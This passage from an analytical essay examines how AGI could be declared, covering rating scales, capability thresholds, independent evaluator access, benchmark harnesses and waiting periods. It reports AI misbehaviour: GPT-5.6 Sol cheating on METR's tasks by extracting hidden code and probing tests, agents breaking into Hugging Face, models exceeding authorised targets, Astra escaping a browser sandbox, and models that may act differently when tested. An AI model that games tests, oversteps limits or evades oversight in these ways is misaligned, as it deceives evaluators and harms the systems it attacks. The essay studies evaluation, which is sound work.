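A panel could check for such a change by re-rating an old, frozen system at every vote. Suppose its members give a 2026 system six out of ten in 2027 and four out of ten in 2029, but learn nothing new about it in between. Their standard has probably risen, and the organisers can account for this when interpreting the vote on a newer system.

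The comparison works only if the same people give both ratings. The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that this is feasible over a short period. It matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated AI's impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10, in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and a change in membership can't explain the rise. Over a longer period, some panel members would leave, and their replacements would have to rate the old system before voting on the new one.

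## The view that AGI should not be declared at all

Some people would prefer that a panel rate what a system can do, for example six out of ten, without voting on whether it is AGI. They think AI's abilities are too uneven for a yes or no to mean much, and that nothing in particular happens on the day a system qualifies. They want companies and governments to respond to specific capabilities instead, such as breaking into computers.

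### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known case for this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war almost at once. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to have no obvious moment of success and no immediate effect on the world.

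Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is economic history. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise around them. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's related argument that a travel-booking agent has to make mistakes in real conditions to learn from them, and that customers may not want to be its test subjects. If this is right, an employer who hears that a company has built AGI has no reason to do anything different the next day. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call such an announcement "not actionable".

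The history is a good reason to doubt sudden change, but it doesn't rule it out. Unlike electricity, AI might do some of the work of adapting firms to its use. Kapoor and Narayanan also allow for one important exception, that AI might improve AI methods at an ever faster rate. They want early warning of that, but point out that definitions of AGI don't measure it. A system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

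Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nobody could identify the right day even if it mattered. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact, like the one in OpenAI's charter, depends on the world as well as the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Nobody has a good way to observe whether a system "truly understands" anything, and developers can train for any published test. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

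That conclusion follows if AGI matters only for its impact, which is what interests Kapoor and Narayanan. But someone who wants to know what a system can do doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it.

### Uneven ability

Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a much better version of o3, the OpenAI model that prompted their essay. This version could play chess better than any person by downloading a chess program, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training. They think it would arguably be AGI under some definitions but would still fail badly at many real tasks.

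*Jagged* is the usual word for this pattern. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are highly competent in some areas and often wrong in neighboring ones, so users can't tell from a good average whether to trust the next answer. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. A system can also use a strength to compensate for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and warn that it can make a system look more general than it is.

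### Altman's objection to the term

In August 2025 CNBC asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied, as Sun (2025) reports in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*. His reason, according to Newsio, was that companies define it differently. AI Magazine (2025) reported that he had already told a business audience it mattered little whether people "declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" as long as progress continued.

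Altman's reason is fair, but he has an interest in the answer and has changed his emphasis more than once. In November 2023 he called the term "ridiculous and meaningless", according to Foundation Capital's *Decoding AGI*. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, a contrast that Goldman (2025) draws in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. Thirteen months after the CNBC interview, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". According to the blogger enlightenedspectator, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that calling the term useless was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute has the opposite worry, that the promise of imminent AGI already distorts policy debates.

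### The Levels of AGI grid

People who dislike the yes-or-no question usually still want a way to describe progress. OpenAI has five levels, and Altman said in January 2025 that he hoped they would replace the question "is it AGI, or is it not AGI?", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. Google DeepMind researchers published a more detailed scheme in 2023. The later conference version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), rates systems on performance and generality. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

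| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
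| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks when compared with people who have the relevant skill. In 2023 the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they counted as "Emerging AGI".

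With the grid, people who seemed to contradict each other can both be right. Morris and colleagues place the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional. They think Competent best matches most other definitions. They rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because people can choose to give a capable system little freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly distinguish capability from power.

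But someone still has to judge where a system falls on the grid. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no set of tasks and no pass mark, though they expect the mark to be very high and below 100%. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 170 of 200 tasks. It is Competent if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if the pass mark is 90%. They even say that demonstrating the required tasks should be enough for "declaring the system to be an AGI". People can therefore dispute several boundaries on the grid, although a mistake at any of them matters less than a mistaken yes or no.

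### What its authors have proposed since

Some of the same researchers have since tried to measure unevenness directly. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, convert a model's score on each task into *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and limit it to between −3 and 3. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those scores,

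*J* = √(Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² / *N*),

where *z̄* is the mean of the *N* scores. A model that is equally good or bad at everything, relative to people, gets zero.

Their worked example uses a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on the contest and −1.02 on the puzzles, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowers *J* to 0.91. *J* fell mostly because the puzzle score, the weaker of the two, rose by about one and a half standard deviations.

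We can't learn much about a whole model from two tasks, and the authors offer the figures only as an illustration. The human groups also differ, since only the contest compares the model with experts. The limit of 3 also causes a problem as models improve. A model four standard deviations above people at one task and ten above them at another would get a jaggedness index of zero, because both scores count as 3.

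The 2026 paper keeps the concept of AGI. It treats a system's level of AGI as the floor of its abilities, with spikes above that floor in particular fields, and recommends tracking both the floor and the spikes. A spike in one field could transform an industry long before the floor reaches human level. A rising floor could also be a warning of harm, because a complicated attack needs planning and specialist knowledge as well as coding. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested how well either measure predicts harm.

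Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, address the missing tests. Three of them helped create the original grid. They divide thinking into ten faculties, such as learning, memory, attention and social cognition, and propose giving the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An independent third party would audit the tasks and results. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty instead of a verdict. Several faculties lacked good tests, so Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

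One profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. This is a much harder standard to meet than being average overall. If the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would meet it. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11. Since most people would fail, anyone who uses this profile to define AGI should explain why machines have to meet it. Burnell and colleagues don't offer it as a definition, but they still call AGI a "critical milestone".

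### Thresholds for particular capabilities

A threshold for one dangerous capability avoids much of this argument, because people who disagree about whether a model is intelligent can still agree that it shouldn't be able to attack a power grid unsupervised.

OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The highest cybersecurity level is Critical, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach it:

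- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having reached the first but not the second. A company can therefore tighten its precautions in stages without anyone having to decide whether the model is AGI.

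OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. Although it had not finished testing Astra, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted network access and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still reported only "preliminary evidence" on 18 August.

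OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

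The restrictions began 25 days before the finding, although "cannot rule out" wasn't the only reason for the delay. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, even though Astra had not taken part.

### How "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof

The other rules for declaring AGI require someone to show that a system qualifies, but under "cannot rule out," the precautions apply until someone shows that the system falls short.

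Suppose three evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20%, 50% and 80%. If the company acts only at 90% confidence, none of these estimates is high enough. If it acts unless the chance is below 5%, all three are, and engineers can restrict the model's network access while the evaluators still disagree.

The reversal also gives a developer a reason to test, because the restrictions stay in place until it produces the evidence needed to lift them. A developer that may carry on until someone proves its system dangerous has a reason not to look very hard for evidence of danger.

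Strictly speaking, though, nobody can ever rule anything out. A usable rule needs a threshold below which doubt can be ignored, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give one. The approach also causes more false alarms, which are easier to accept when the company can undo the precautions, as with a provisional declaration of AGI.

"We cannot rule out Critical" leads to action because the framework ties that level to particular safeguards. Saying "we cannot rule out AGI" would be much less useful. Under a loose enough definition, no one could have ruled out AGI in 2023, and it isn't clear what anyone should have done about it.

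### Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold

Critics can reply that capability thresholds need the same five things as a declaration of AGI: a system, a standard, evidence, a judge and a timetable. OpenAI supplied nearly all of these for Astra, since it wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and decided when to announce the result. It also concluded that its own safeguards were good enough for release. In August it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing, but its September announcement names no outside body that confirmed the finding. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as an internal policy, so OpenAI can rewrite it.

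In the rule's wording, "many" critical systems is as vague as "most" economically valuable work. OpenAI's published test results come from a version of Astra with special access for cybersecurity work, not the one ordinary customers get, so the rule also has to specify which version counts.

Still, evidence that a system has crossed a danger threshold is easier to check than evidence of general intelligence. An outside expert can run an attack program and see whether it takes over the browser. The larger weakness is that a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody thought to include, so even people who never want to call anything AGI have good reason to keep measuring general ability as well.

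### People who still need a yes or no

The two people in the January bet can't settle it with a profile of ten percentiles. They could have bet instead on whether OpenAI would classify a model as Critical by December, and would have had a clear answer on 1 September. But that bet has all the problems of relying on a developer's announcement.

Some contracts can avoid the term "AGI". According to natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032. Forecasters who have already answered a question about AGI can't avoid the term, because someone has to resolve or cancel the question.

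Refusing to declare AGI won't stop companies from declaring it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect enormous incentives to announce it, since company valuations may depend partly on the promise of AGI. They would tell everyone to ignore the announcement, but investors and voters may not. Independent experts could give them better information without endorsing a single definition of AGI. For instance, if the experts first agreed on the tasks and the pass mark, they could report that a system is Competent but not Expert on the Levels of AGI grid.

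## How much independent testing can establish

Someone outside the company has to test an AI system before experts can rate it or vote on whether it is AGI. What outsiders learn depends on what the company lets them do. For example, an outside researcher working in the company's office can check very different claims from a reporter at a launch event.

### Five kinds of access

| Access | What outsiders can do | What they can check | What they still can't see |
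|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Watch tasks that the developer chose | That the system did these tasks at least once | Failed attempts and help from staff |
| Public product | Ask anything a customer may ask | What customers actually get | Abilities that safeguards block |
| Programming access | Run thousands of trials and change the harness | Success rates, costs and the effect of the harness | Whether the model trained on the test |
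| Pre-release access with safeguards off | Test abilities that the public version refuses to use | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How the developer's own staff use it |
| Work inside the developer's offices | Compare saved versions, read training records, interview staff | When an ability first appeared, and under what conditions | Whatever the contract excludes |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a more formal scale, which also covers what evaluators know about the model and how long they have. Access ranges from sending questions and reading the answers to inspecting the model's internal workings and retraining it. Charnock and colleagues warn that tests of the commercial product alone can understate a model's capabilities, because safeguards block some answers and usage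 limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials. A model that refuses a chemistry question gets the same score as one that can't answer it. Evaluators are more likely to tell the two apart if they can read the model's reasoning or test a version without safeguards.

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testers can give a system an exam in that time, but they can hardly find out whether it can run a project for a month.

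### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Even with good access, an independent tester must choose the test conditions, and that choice can completely change the result. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo a move. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which makes general knowledge less useful.

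For ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many moves the system needs. If successful human players typically finish a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI's score for that level is

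(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. An AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Later levels count for more. People who gave up don't affect *h*, so the baseline is fairly demanding. On the other hand, only moves count, and a model may think for as long as it likes before making one.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

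### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published its two headline results for Astra on the day the model launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, both on games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes and discards the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

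| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different settings, maximum effort for one and high effort for the other, but this barely affects the gap, which is still 36 points at maximum effort on both harnesses. Oddly, the table shows that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because without it Astra does its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

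OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out the game afresh after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but, unlike the human players, could not remember the plans behind them, and the oldest moves disappeared as the record grew. When OpenAI turned on the memory settings it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

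ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, which the foundation argues a future AGI should be able to cope with. It also worries that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is good evidence against harnesses designed around particular games, but much weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, which adds general memory features and worked on nearly every game in the set.

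The 99.9% is therefore the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games with its normal memory, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models. Mixing the two makes comparisons misleading. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

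Results from other harnesses make it harder to tell how unusual Astra's result is. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. If that score is for the public games, it proves little, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. If it also holds for the private games, a near-perfect score doesn't require Astra.

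Independent testing can also show how much a result cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it played each of the 55 games in the set once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed, so Astra cost about 19 times as much as a human who completed a game. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost at most five times as much as a human. Solving puzzles isn't an occupation, but a system that had Astra's cost ratio when doing a job would fail that definition.

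ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games are small and closed, and their goals are fixed.

### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Before the launch, OpenAI sent reporters draft publicity that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version gave a higher score. In ARC Prize's full table, 98.6% is the result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to its best run. Choosing the best of six runs inflates a score, though here only by a point or two.

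Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its internal test of how often Astra makes things up. TNW reports that the published rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in OpenAI's technical documentation and found that it didn't even give the number of test items. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a separate test by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found a rate of 51%. Both tests showed a large improvement over Sol, which had a rate of 12.2% on OpenAI's test and 92% on Artificial Analysis's. But if a rule required "an error rate below 10%", Astra would pass on OpenAI's test and fail on Artificial Analysis's.

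### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its score by breaking the rules of a test. The nonprofit METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

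| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator leaves those five out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first method puts the model's time horizon below 20 hours.

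Counting cheating as failure seems right for a claim of AGI, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. But 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have done honestly.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR had unusually good access, including to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. This access helped METR see what had gone wrong, but METR lacked a set of long tasks that Sol couldn't cheat on.

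The terms of METR's access also limit how far the public can rely on the result. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

### What a clean record is worth

Some claims are about what a system never does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%.

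How reassuring 0% is depends on the number of trials. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that evaluators can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 50 trials the upper limit is 5.8%, and evaluators need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

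Even a 1% failure rate matters, because AGI is supposed to do long pieces of work. If a project has 100 steps and an error at any step ruins it, a system that fails 1% of the time at each step will ruin 63% of its projects.

The 300 trials also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluators run 30 tasks ten times each, and the system always gets the same result when it repeats a task. They then have only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

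The limit applies only to tasks like the ones the testers tried. Three hundred clean results in programming are no evidence of how well a system negotiates with a supplier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to learn much from results outside the specific settings of a test. Reuel adds that results vary more when evaluators test a whole system or a group of agents instead of a single model.

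The calculation is also unreliable if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. It might be more careful than it is at work, or perform below its real ability, and more trials of the same kind would only make the evaluators more confident of the wrong figure. METR saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR warns that later models that misbehave much less in tests may have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody could check this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

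### Systems that outsiders can't question

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to AGI Society, OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, and used Astra to write the proof in a formal language and verify it. Because the announcement came within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements about AGI, it was easy to credit Astra with the other model's work.

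Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. If the proof is correct and they trust OpenAI about where it came from, they will know that the model produced it, perhaps with help. They still won't know how many attempts it took, what people contributed, or whether the same model can do unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday.

A published proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of finding one in 5,000 attempts. Published output is enough to support a claim that AI has solved a famous problem, however many attempts it took. But AGI is a claim about a wide range of tasks, so published output is weaker evidence for it when the company chooses which successes to publish.

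A developer that won't let outsiders use a model could still let them set the questions. The outsiders might send 200 sealed tasks and require every answer within a day, along with the cost of producing it. The company couldn't hide failures, and its staff would have little time to help the model. But someone would still have to check that the answers came from that model alone, rather than from several models or human experts.

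Another option is to give a few outsiders confidential access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's reasoning. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could publish. METR could learn much more this way than from published outputs because it could choose its own questions, but the public has to trust METR's account of the answers.

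### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

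Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, an independent evaluator, were working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, says they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. The main exclusions are customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers and the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it can't veto publication, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

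An earlier METR project gives some idea of how redactions work in practice. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and concluded that the company had made about two years of progress in one year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who stressed that this project was separate from the September commitment. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up too.

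METR's access to Anthropic allowed it to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme began on 16 November, when the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

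| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
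| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that remain internal |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The assessors still have more access than outsiders had in the summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent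 at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents.

None of these assessments is about AGI, but a panel that wanted to backdate a declaration would need similar access to test saved versions of the model. Six weeks might be enough for those tests, but it would be too short to judge how a system performs over months of real work. The best evidence on that is probably in the customer data that even Anthropic withholds.

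## How long a waiting period should last

Measuring how a system performs over six months of real work takes at least six months. A waiting period long enough to catch failures that take months to appear also delays a decision that may be correct. The best length depends on how quickly outsiders find mistakes and how much harm the delay does.

Knowing how long false AGI claims usually last would help in setting a waiting period, but there have been too few formal claims to tell. The closest evidence is how long people have taken to correct mistakes in AI tests.

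### How long mistakes in tests have lasted

| Test | In use from | Correction or audit | Delay | What was wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, version 1.1 | January 2026 | 3 March 2026 | At least 1 month | A statistical setting distorted the results | Too high for recent models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 11 months | 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal | Too low |
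| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 23 February 2026 | 18 months | Tests rejected correct answers, and models had seen some solutions in training | Too low on some problems, too high on others |

These were errors in tests, and none of them refuted a claim of AGI. But anyone who had declared or denied AGI based on one of these scores would have relied on the error too.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of a task, and finding where it crosses 50%. METR (2026) explains that its software penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The delay may have been much longer than a month, because version 1.1 used the same method as the original version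 from March 2025, and METR doesn't say when it introduced the mistake.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%, and a rule that required 90% would have excluded every system, however good. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were higher across the board after the update, but the ranking of models was similar.

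SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software, was an attempt to correct an earlier test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened the original problems. Three of them labelled each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if even one saw a serious flaw. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems were faulty. Some tests required the program to use a particular function name that was not in the instructions.

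That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had not seen the solutions in training and failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, and OpenAI had begun to wonder whether progress had slowed because of the models or the test. Models that had seen the solutions could pass problems that should have been nearly impossible, and OpenAI counted 31 such successes by GPT-5.2.

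OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

The three delays in the table average about ten months. This is a poor estimate of how long a typical mistake lasts, because it is based on only three cases and the table can't include mistakes that nobody has found. Still, it suggests that a wait of a few weeks would miss many mistakes.

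Waiting also doesn't reduce some kinds of uncertainty. METR considers its choice of tasks a bigger problem than its choice of statistics. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its confidence intervals often extend to half or double the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. A panel could wait a year and still have this problem unless somebody wrote more long tasks.

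### How much changes during the wait

A long waiting period might do harm because AI technology keeps changing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a one-year waiting period would span roughly seven leaders.

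Many of those changes were small, so the number of leaders overstates how much the technology improved. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a panel that took a year to decide would be judging a system about 14 points behind the best available one, a wider gap than the roughly eight or nine points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Its decision could still be useful. If the older system qualified as AGI, a newer one that is at least as good at everything would qualify too, and historians would have a date for when AGI was reached. The delay does more harm when someone needs to act on the answer. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. During those months, a government that wants safeguards on a capability may have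 to deal with only one or two companies. After a year, the capability may be on thousands of private computers. The lag varies by ability, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

The time needed to test a model and publish the results also sets a practical minimum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public results 15 days after release, but took 11 weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro. A panel that had to decide on Gemini 3 Pro within two months of its release would not have had METR's result.

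### A simple model of the best wait

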